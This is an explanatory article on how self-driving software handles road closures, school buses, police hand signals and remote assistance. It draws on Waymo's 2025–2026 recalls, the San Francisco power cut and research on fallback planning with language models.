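The alternative is to treat the closure as a constraint, which is equivalent to making λ infinite. The planner first discards every path that enters the closed lane and then chooses the lowest-cost path from the rest, so the car drops back regardless of the closed lane's cost.

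A strict constraint can leave the planner with no permitted path. A car that notices the cones late may already be inside the closed lane, where even stopping breaks the rule. One solution is to rank the rules, as Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019 with what they called rulebooks. Doing better on a lower rule, such as avoiding delay, then can't make up for breaking a higher one, such as staying out of a closure.

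A strict ranking can lead a planner to ignore a signal for very little gain in safety. If avoiding collisions comes first, as most people would have it, the planner would enter the closed lane, which has the lowest estimated collision cost in the table, 0.1 against 0.2. The difference is only a tenth of a percentage point. The ranking works only if the planner treats small differences in risk as ties, so that only a serious threat outranks the cones.

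### Six cars in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more robotaxis did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that cars also passed flashing lights.

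In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo blames the software for "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", for not recognising the construction zone, or for both. A car that doesn't recognise a closure needs better perception, while one that recognises it and swerves in anyway needs different priorities. Waymo attributed the Phoenix cases to signs the cars did not recognise. It gave both faults for the Bay Area cases but did not say how many of the seven cars had each, or what the other hazards were.

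The company restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. The remedy addressed both faults and added some protection for cars that still got in:

- The software became better at recognising freeway construction zones.
- It gave construction zones more priority over other freeway hazards.
- It reduced speed when the car detected that it *might* be in a construction zone, and responded better to emergency vehicles there.
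- Waymo improved its advance information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available to a car that had entered one.

Slowing down on suspicion is sensible because the software doesn't have to be sure. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 73 m to stop from 60 mph but only 22 m from 30 mph, so a slower car is more likely to stop in time if a worker steps out.

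Waymo began installing the software on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless vehicle by June 29. In a statement reported in eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, the company said it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and contacted regulators itself.

### Eleven more closed-lane events

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents for the next recall (26E086) list eight closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the same documents, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The three cars on November 9 entered a closure on Highway 101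 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

| Date in 2026 | Events | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 | Passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| May 18 | 7 | Drove between cones in the Bay Area |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 9 | 3 | Entered lanes closed with cones near Burlingame |

According to Rivers, another Waymo car tried to pass a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco the day after the Burlingame entries. In a traffic break, police cars drive slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. The Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too.

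In a traffic break, police direct drivers through the movement and flashing lights of their cars, without cones or signs. A planner that treats the police cars only as slow vehicles may try to overtake them on an empty shoulder. This is one plausible explanation for what the car did, but Waymo has not confirmed it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that "recurring incursions" into active construction zones made Waymo's freeway operations an imminent hazard, and that the traffic break had contributed to the decision. The department said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that had followed May 18. It will lift the order when Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo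 on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions.

Waymo also paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets, but planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the fleet is again running mainly on local roads and minor state highways. Waymo filed the recall on November 19, and it covers 4,488 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo has no final remedy yet, and its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

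Waymo attributes the closed-lane events to unusual circumstances and describes its recalls as a standard part of refining the system. It also reports that none of the eleven autumn events led to a collision or an injury, but this is weak evidence of safety. If each entry carried the same independent chance of a collision, eleven entries without one would rule out only a chance above about 24%, at the 95% confidence level.

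These counts don't show whether the June remedy reduced the rate of such events, because they come without freeway mileage, and Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn than in the spring. The remedy clearly did not eliminate the problem, however. The cars near Burlingame failed at the same task as those in May, with cones marking the closed lane. Wilkins quotes the defect description for the new recall as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which no longer mentions other hazards. Perhaps the change in priorities worked and recognition remained the weak point, but a short quotation is limited evidence for that.

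The events also cluster, with at least 15 of the 24 happening on three days (April 19, May 18 and November 9). Robotaxis in a fleet run the same software, so if one mishandles a confusing closure, the next probably will too. Human drivers would make different mistakes there, and most would make none. An operator that learns of the first entry within minutes can close that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet, which would prevent most of the events on a day like May 18 if the cars were entering the same closure.

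Other companies' cars have entered construction sites too. In August 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into a street-paving site in San Francisco and got stuck in wet concrete. In August 2025, a robotaxi operated by the Chinese company Baidu fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board. No published account describes what the software detected in either case, so it is unclear whether poor recognition or poor priorities were to blame. Sensors detect both hazards badly, since wet concrete is as flat as a finished road and lidar easily misses holes, so the barriers and signs around them may be the only warning that arrives in time.

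### The school bus and the cost of waiting

The cars in the freeway cases failed to obey a signal, whereas Waymo's school-bus recall concerns cars that obeyed one but stopped obeying it too soon.

When a US school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and drivers must stay stopped until these signals end. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for the bus, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

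The cause was a feature designed to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the path.

This is circular, because the car had stopped for the stop arm, and being stopped near the bus made it look like an obstruction. A school bus with its arm out isn't trying to go anywhere, so a car can hardly be delaying it. The software had enough information to determine this, but the courtesy feature could act without using it.

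The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. According to Waymo, the trouble began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software was more likely to classify a car as blocking the bus, which changed how Waymo's cars treated a stop arm.

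This is a practical reason to use constraints. When a system weighs a signal against other considerations, the signal's priority depends on every module that contributes to that weighing, and an update to any of them can lower it. A final check that rejects any path past an extended stop arm would have worked the same way before and after the August release.

Penalties that grow with time cause a related problem. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 0.1 for every second of delay and 5 for disobeying a stop signal. Once the expected wait exceeds 50 seconds, going carries a lower penalty than staying. The penalty for disobeying may look large in a test with a ten-second stop, but a flagger can hold traffic for several minutes. Nothing in Waymo's filing suggests that this happened to its cars, but the same arithmetic applies to any planner that weighs a fixed penalty against a growing one.

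In the first known event, on September 22, 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus's arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. Between November 5 and 17, the company installed a fix across the fleet so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, in December. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all for events between September 25 and November 14.

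In its defence, Waymo said that no collisions had occurred and that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they passed the bus. That ability is only limited reassurance, because the stop arm protects children who are about to run out from in front of the bus, where the car's sensors may not be able to detect them. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison is fair for judging overall risk, but it doesn't excuse a fault that was introduced by a software change and could be removed by another.

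In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a follow-up inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the query covers nearly 3,000 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo had reported that the fix was installed.

The courtesy feature may not have caused those later violations. A car can also pass a school bus illegally because it never stopped, for example if another vehicle hid the stop arm or the car approached from a side street. The recall mainly corrected the behavior of cars that had already stopped or were stopping, although the same release included other improvements around school buses. The recall could therefore fix the fault it describes, and cars could still break the same law for other reasons.

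Investigators also need to know how often the vehicles encountered stopped school buses, because a growing fleet could record more violations even as each car improved. NHTSA asked Waymo for this count for each vehicle in a December 2025 information request. Having both counts would let investigators compare the violation rate before and after the update.

### An officer hidden from view

The second recall that Waymo filed on November 19, 2026 concerns people who direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision at an intersection where, according to Claims Journal, a Waymo car was obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers' article describes the wider fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had already finished installing a correction by November 6.

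Two kinds of fault could produce this behaviour. The software may have stopped tracking the officer as soon as the officer was out of the cameras' view, or it may have kept tracking the officer but treated the instruction as over. In either case, the traffic light would have been the only signal the car could still detect, and if it was green, it would have appeared to permit the car to go.

Uber's test car in Tempe had a similar weakness in predicting motion, because its software ignored a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. A planner that works only from the latest camera frame will have this problem with every temporary signal. The planner needs to store the instruction separately from the sighting, recording who gave it, what it was, which lanes it covers and when the car last had evidence of it.

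The stored instruction can then carry a probability that it still applies. Suppose officers at intersections hold traffic for a minute on average, and a hold is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted. If the car lost sight of the officer t seconds ago and has learned nothing since, the probability that the instruction is still in force is

P = e^(−t/60)

P is 92% after 5 seconds and 61% after 30. A planner that uses only the current frame effectively sets P to zero as soon as a van drives between the car and the officer.

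Failing to detect the officer is evidence only if the car would have detected an officer who was there. Bayes' rule expresses this as a factor that multiplies the odds:

factor = P(no detection if the officer is there) / P(no detection if the officer has left)

While a van blocks the view, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. Suppose the detector misses 5% of officers in plain view and never detects one who isn't there. Once the van has gone, the factor is 0.05. After 5 seconds out of sight, the odds that the officer's instruction still applies were about 11.5 to 1. One clear view without an officer cuts them to 0.58 to 1, a probability of 37%, and a second independent view cuts the probability to 3%. The next video frame would not count as independent, for the reasons given earlier.

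The figures are invented, and an officer who has walked to the far kerb may still be in charge. But the method distinguishes a blocked view from an empty intersection, which a car needs to do when it loses sight of an officer.

Elapsed time alone is a poor reason for the car to move. If it waited for P to fall to 1% without new evidence, it would stand still for more than four and a half minutes. With a shorter limit, it might move while the officer was still holding traffic.

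### What counts as the end of a signal

Different signals end in different ways, so a single timer won't work for all of them. For each kind, developers can specify which events let the car stop obeying the signal and which don't.

| Signal | Evidence that it has ended | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | Red lights off and stop arm retracted | The car seems to be in the way of the bus |
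| Officer holding traffic | The officer waves the car on, or a clear view shows that the officer has left | The officer is out of sight |
| Flagger's paddle | SLOW side showing, with a wave | The paddle turns edge-on |
| Lane closed by cones | The row ends and the lane opens to traffic again | A gap between two cones |
| Traffic break | The police cars leave the lanes or release the traffic | An empty shoulder |

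The school bus is the easiest of these because it has a built-in signal that shows when to stop yielding. But the lights and arm don't mark exactly when the danger starts and ends. In its information request, NHTSA also asked about cars that passed a bus while it was beginning to extend its arm or finishing letting passengers on or off. A car designed to be cautious would therefore start yielding slightly before the arm is fully out, and look for children still crossing after the arm has folded away.

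A lane closure covers a distance as well as a period of time. The planner should treat a row of cones as one continuous line, so that the lane stays closed between them. If the cones are 37 m apart and the wind knocks one over, it leaves a 74 m gap, which a car at 60 mph takes nearly three seconds to pass. Software that connects cones only up to the normal spacing would treat that gap as an opening. It would be safer to keep the lane closed past the gap until the car has seen a long stretch without cones, or other vehicles using the lane normally.

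Remembering signals for longer can make a car obey ones that no longer apply. Crews sometimes leave a sign or a few cones behind, and a closure entered in the map can outlast the work. A car that needs clear proof that the road is open before it moves will sometimes wait unnecessarily, with traffic building up behind it. Strict obedience also makes false signals more effective, since a prankster with six cones could close a street to a whole fleet. Unless it is already boxed in, a car can often avoid a long wait by taking another route, without having to determine whether the closure is real.

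### Keeping exceptions narrow

A car sometimes has to disobey a signal. If a truck is about to crush it against a barrier, the car should move into a closed lane, provided it can do so without hitting anyone. A police officer may also direct traffic into a coned-off lane or through a red light, and US drivers generally have to follow the officer. Software can handle the officer's directions with a ranking of signals, because they replace one signal with another of higher authority. The emergency is harder to handle because the planner has to decide that there is one.

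A developer could require all of the following before a hazard lets the car cross a line of cones:

1. The estimated chance of a serious collision on the current path is above a fixed level, such as 20%.
2. Braking within the open lanes would not bring it below that level.
3. The sensors have a clear view of the part of the closed lane that the car would use.
4. The car brakes as it enters, and then stops or leaves at the first safe place.

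In the example of the drifting truck, the collision risk was 2% and the car could drop back, so neither of the first two conditions for the exception was met. Even after the false alarm raised the risk to 7%, the car would stay out of the closed lane. A courtesy feature could never trigger the exception, because blocking a bus doesn't threaten anyone with a collision.

The 20% level is arbitrary, and with a high level the car will sometimes accept a real risk of being hit to stay out of a closed lane that turns out to be empty. The right level depends on how often closed lanes contain people and how often the software detects emergencies that don't exist. Fleet records could supply estimates of both. Waymo gives neither in its filing for the first freeway recall, though it blames a misplaced priority on "other freeway hazards", which suggests that the cars were reacting to hazards that did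 not justify entering a closed lane.

Courtesy also deserves some weight. San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 about robotaxis blocking its vehicles, and a feature that clears the way is a reasonable response. It can operate safely as long as the car still obeys signals. For example, a car stopped for a school bus might edge towards the kerb to make room for an ambulance without passing the bus.

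Exceptions that people grant also need limits. In its information request, NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria its driving software and remote assistance staff use to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. A remote worker who sees a stationary bus and a line of waiting traffic could reach the same wrong conclusion as the software, especially if the stop arm is outside the camera view.

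## Asking a remote person or falling back to a safe stop

Sometimes a car gets close to a few cones and still can't tell whether they close its lane or fell off a truck. It can slow down to gather more views, take another route, ask a person for help, or enter a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state for a vehicle that can't continue safely. A sensible order puts the steps that are easiest to undo first:

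1. Slow down and look again, if a closer view would help and the car can still stop short of the cones.
2. Take another route, if there is a turning or an open lane before the cones. The car then doesn't have to work out what they mean.
3. Ask a person, once the car is slow or stationary and has a working connection.
4. Enter a minimal risk condition if no answer comes in time or the answer doesn't settle the question. A shoulder or parking space is best, and the driving lane is the last resort.

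The robotaxi company Motional describes a similar order for the later steps in its letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026. The car stops safely and sends a remote agent a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another. If that fails, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

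### How long a car can wait for an answer

At 30 m/s (67 mph), a car covers 300 m in the ten seconds a person might need to study the scene and reply. If the reply is "stop", the car travels another 90 m before it stops, given the delay and braking assumed earlier.

| Speed | Travelled in 10 seconds | Distance to stop afterwards | Detection range needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 300 m | 90 m | 390 m |
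| 15 m/s | 150 m | 26 m | 176 m |
| 5 m/s | 50 m | 5 m | 55 m |

A car that recognises cones reliably at 100 m can wait ten seconds for an answer only if it is going slower than about 9 m/s (20 mph). Human advice therefore helps mainly after the car has slowed or stopped. Motional reports that its remote agents usually deal with cars that are stationary or moving very slowly, and Waymo writes that its cars' requests to remote staff aren't meant to help avoid collisions.

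Network delay accounts for little of the wait. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 milliseconds for agents in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, criticises that difference and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But that research concerns a person steering the car. For a stationary car waiting for advice, an extra tenth of a second matters much less than whether an agent is free to answer.

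### What remote staff may do

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, or about one per 43 vehicles. Half of the agents were in the Philippines. A team in the US handles the most complex cases, such as collisions and contact with police. Agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car resolves most requests itself before the answer arrives.

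The companies differ in how much authority they give these agents.

| Company | What remote staff may do | What the vehicle does without them |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Looks for a place to pull over if the connection fails |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Can pull over by itself |
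| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| Tesla | Suggest or change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not described |

Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. At that speed, the car takes about 11 seconds to travel 10 m. When Waymo wrote to the senator, it had never used the tool outside training.

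None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles need help, and the number of remote agents doesn't rule out frequent requests. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each request took an agent 20 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer 12,600 requests an hour, or one for every 1.9 miles. The true rate is probably far lower.

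Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026, a drop it credits to better lane changes and avoidance. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show how far the number of requests fell. They suggest that remote assistance now involves driving around strange objects less often than interpreting scenes.

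Remote advice can also fail on questions of interpretation. According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. This happened even though all the companies say their software would reject dangerous advice. A car can use its own sensors to check that a suggested path is free of obstacles, but checking an answer about whether a signal still applies is much harder, because that is the question the car needed help with.

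Philip Koopman, a critic of the industry's safety claims, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the car and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. The school bus case supports that view, since neither the assistant nor the software caught the error.

### When the stop is the hazard

Stopping can also put people at risk. A car that stops in a live lane can be hit from behind, and other drivers may swerve into the next lane to get past it. At an emergency scene, a stopped car can block a fire engine or an ambulance.

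SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the steps firefighters must then follow, each of which takes a firefighter away from the emergency. They first try to direct the car with hand signals. If it doesn't respond, they contact the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If remote staff can't move the car, the company may release it for a firefighter to drive away.

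A minimal risk condition therefore depends on where the car stops as well as on the car itself. Before the car stops, its planner should check whether it would block a junction, a railway crossing or the only way past an emergency. A car that can't tell whether a road is closed might do better to drive 50 m back to a side street than to wait in front of the cones.

### The San Francisco power cut

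On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Drivers must treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's cars follow this rule, but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

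Waymo (2026) reports in a filing with California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. The cars were designed to wait for an answer, so some stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve around them.

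| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation begin to surge |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car then blocks |
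| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stalled cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Immobilised cars also blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay. In total, the city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA considers this an undercount because staff were too busy with the emergency to record every incident.

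Waymo first claimed that its own count was confidential, then released it. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at least 63 according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

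Waymo points out that some of the stops happened away from dark signals, for other reasons such as ordinary congestion. It also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of those crossings without one. The cars could evidently handle a dark signal, but the system failed because too many cars asked for help at once.

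Waymo's telephone line for emergency services became overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Anyone trying to free a blocked ambulance that evening had to compete for Waymo's help with others who had the same problem.

### Failures that a whole fleet shares

Staffing based on average demand works only if cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 829 cars has a 1% chance of needing an agent at any given moment. If the cars' problems are independent, about eight need one at once, and the number will almost never exceed 20. A company might reasonably keep 20 agents ready. If a power cut raises the chance to 10% for every car, about 83 need help together and most of them have to wait. (These percentages are invented.)

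The waiting cars then slow down other traffic, which creates more confusing scenes and more requests for remote help. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the system handles each car separately.

A fallback also has to work when the connection is fine but nobody answers. Waymo told the senator that its cars look for a place to pull over when they lose contact with remote staff, but a car whose request is waiting in a long queue hasn't lost contact. Aurora has a broader requirement that its trucks remain safe if an agent doesn't respond "for whatever reason". A time limit on each request would achieve this, though what the car does next should depend on the question. At a dark traffic signal, it can treat the intersection as a four-way stop, which is the rule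 anyway. At a row of cones, it should stay out of the lane and look for another route.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as having no power, which gives the cars more context, so they send far fewer requests. But every car in the region then also depends on that mark being correct, so the cars should still look for working signals and for officers directing traffic.

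Operators can also reduce the number of cars before staff become overloaded. Zoox told the senator that it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Waymo tracked a storm that brought heavy rain to the Bay Area on November 18, 2026, cut its fleet in advance, and paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Two cars still got stuck, one of them at a flooded intersection, but that was far fewer than in the power cut.

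San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. An earthquake could cut power and mobile networks together, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage already disrupted mobile service. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill covering where remote staff work, their qualifications, network delay and reporting. As described, the bill would not directly address the capacity to answer many cars at once, which failed in December.

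### Keeping several fallbacks open

A language model on board or in the cloud could do some of the work of a remote agent without a queue for a person. It still needs time to answer, and the vehicle has to remain safe in the meantime. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a system called AESOP that plans for this delay:

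1. A fast check turns a description of the scene into a vector and compares it with vectors from past normal operation. It raises an alarm if even the closest match is unusually poor.
2. A slower language model then decides whether the anomaly is harmless. If it isn't, the model chooses from a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a field.
3. Throughout, the planner maintains one path to the goal and one to each available fallback.

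The planner makes all of these paths begin with the same control command, so the next step towards the goal always leaves at least one fallback available. It also makes the fallback paths share their commands for the first K time steps, where K is the most steps the language model may take to answer. After an alarm, the robot follows these shared commands, usually slowing down, so it can still reach every fallback when the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues proved that the robot then reaches the chosen fallback within a fixed time if a safe set of paths existed at the start and the model answers within K steps.

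They tested this in 500 simulated scenarios with a delivery drone, allowing 1.5 seconds for the model's answer.

| Planner | Reached the chosen fallback |
|---|---|
| Looks for a fallback only after detecting danger | 15% |
| Keeps a fallback open but ignores the model's delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The 100% figure measures whether the drone could carry out the model's choice, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

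The researchers also flew a real drone meant to land on a red box. When another drone occupied the red box, the landing drone diverted to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it moved to a holding zone and hovered. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, but the language model correctly let the landing continue. The fast check ran about 19 times a second on the drone's computer. GPT-3.5 took an average of 3.1 seconds to answer and GPT-4 took 18.9, both much longer than the simulation had allowed. Newer models can be faster, but the guarantee depends on allowing enough time for the slowest answer.

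The tests with cars covered only detection, in the simulated scenes with billboards and trucks carrying traffic lights. Given perfect descriptions of the objects, the best version of the fast check caught 95% of the anomalies with a 5% false alarm rate. A version that worked directly from images also had a 5% false alarm rate, but this rose to 57% when its stored examples came only from other routes, because it flagged normal scenes on unfamiliar streets as anomalies.

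Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, move the slow reasoning to before the alarm. Their system, FORTRESS, uses a vision-language model during normal operation to find possible places to stop, such as empty flat roofs for a drone. Another model lists general dangers, such as "worker injury". For each danger φ, the system scores a position x by

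θ(x) = Δ − d(x, φ)

Here d is the distance in meaning between the danger and a description of what is near x, and Δ is a threshold set from descriptions of safe scenes. A positive score marks the position as unsafe. In one example, a ladder is safe but a person on a ladder is not, although the safe descriptions included no such scene.

On a real drone, finding places to stop took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. Once an alarm went off, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and planning a path took 1.28 seconds. A car at 30 m/s would travel about 39 m in those 1.29 seconds.

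In tests with a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version of the safety check caught 82% of the unsafe scenes and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, asked about each scene directly, caught all the unsafe scenes but wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones. The same version of the safety check with a different text model caught only 51% of the unsafe scenes.

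FORTRESS can't yet use a fallback that moves, such as merging into a lane of traffic. This is a serious limit for cars, because a car in the middle lane of a freeway has to cross moving traffic to reach a safe place, while a drone can hover and a ship can hold its position. The default is much simpler at sea. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a vision-language model picks a numbered manoeuvre for an autonomous vessel. If its output arrives too late or in an invalid form, the vessel holds its position and alerts a remote operations centre. A person can take over with a joystick at any time.

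Other researchers are building fallbacks into vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) trains such models to hold still, after checking that holding still is appropriate. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) adds a separate cautious controller to a driving model. If a monitor detects a problem, the controller disables lane changes and cuts the speed by 40%. Neither of the monitor's two triggers fired in the benchmark, so the results don't show whether the controller makes the car safer.

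## Teaching the system a new object and a new response

A remote agent can guide a car around an unfamiliar barrier, but that car and others may need the same help next time unless the developer turns the encounter into training data and updates the software.

### From an encounter to an update

The car first has to save the encounter. A fleet records far more than anyone can review, so developers choose which events make a car save its recording, such as hard braking, a request for help or a high unfamiliarity score. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) reports that Tesla collects data this way across its fleet, while Waymo tests mainly in simulation and then checks the results on real roads. Waymo also uses a "critic" model to find poor driving in its records. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that this model has covered more than 100 million autonomous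 miles and that the cases it flags go into a simulator for further training.

Triggers miss much of what the car misses. If the software never registers a chain across a driveway and the car turns off before reaching it, nothing triggers a recording. Developers therefore also search stored data. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, ranked about 200,000 driving scenes by rarity. A language model listed the elements in each scene's description, and each element e received a score of roughly

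r(e) = log(N / n_e)

where N is the number of images and n_e is the number that contain the element. An element in 20 of 200,000 images scores 9.2, and one in half of them scores 0.7. A scene's score is the sum over its elements, with a correction for long lists. Police officers, ships and geese were among the rarest elements. A row of cones across a road could still score low, because cones are common and the score ignores their arrangement.

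Software can then group recordings of similar objects, and a person decides what each group is. A new delivery robot that appears in 500 recordings justifies a new class, but a sofa seen once in the road hardly does. Feeney and colleagues distinguish an outlier, a rare event that the existing model allows for, from a novelty, which requires a change to the model. They also tested methods for sorting the new objects in their Minecraft scenes into classes, and concluded that the problem remains unsolved when some classes are much rarer than others.

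Labelling images by hand is slow. For *SearchAD* (2026), a collection of driving images with rare objects, annotators spent more than a minute on each image and the project took eight months. At one minute each, 100,000 images would take almost 1,700 hours. Automatic labelling is faster, but developers usually filter out labels that look unreliable, and this can remove the rare cases they were looking for. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) found evidence that a filter for images of construction workers rejected some body poses more than others.

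The developer then retrains the model, tests it on both new and familiar objects, and releases it to the fleet. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known school-bus violation to finish installing a fix. It took six weeks to do the same after its cars entered closed freeway lanes in May 2026. Similar failures occurred after both updates.

### Why a name is not enough

If a road agency introduces a folding barricade, the developer needs labelled images of it at many distances and in different light to train a detector to recognize it. These images don't teach the car how to respond, so the developer also needs scenes in which the barricade closes a lane, stands folded on the verge or has fallen over, each paired with the right response.

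*DriveFoundry* (2026) describes a production process that separates these two kinds of data. One workflow labels facts about the scene, such as objects, lanes and signal states. The other prepares labels for driving decisions and reports any missing evidence to the first. People review the output of both.

Both lines also use the path the recorded vehicle drove, which can be a misleading guide to the right response. If every recording shows a car passing folded barricades on the verge, a model that copies those paths may also drive past an open barricade in its lane. A robotaxi's recording may even contain the mistake the developer wants to remove, in which case someone has to supply the correct response, such as taking the previous exit.

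Developers can also improve a vehicle's response without adding a new object class. For example, Waymo's June 2026 update made its cars slow down when they only might be in a construction zone.

### Adding classes without losing old ones

A neural network trained only on new classes tends to lose its ability to recognize the old ones, because training changes the weights they depend on. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) describes another cause in object detectors. If fire hydrants are the new class, a training image may have a label for a hydrant but none for a car in the same image. Training then treats the car as background.

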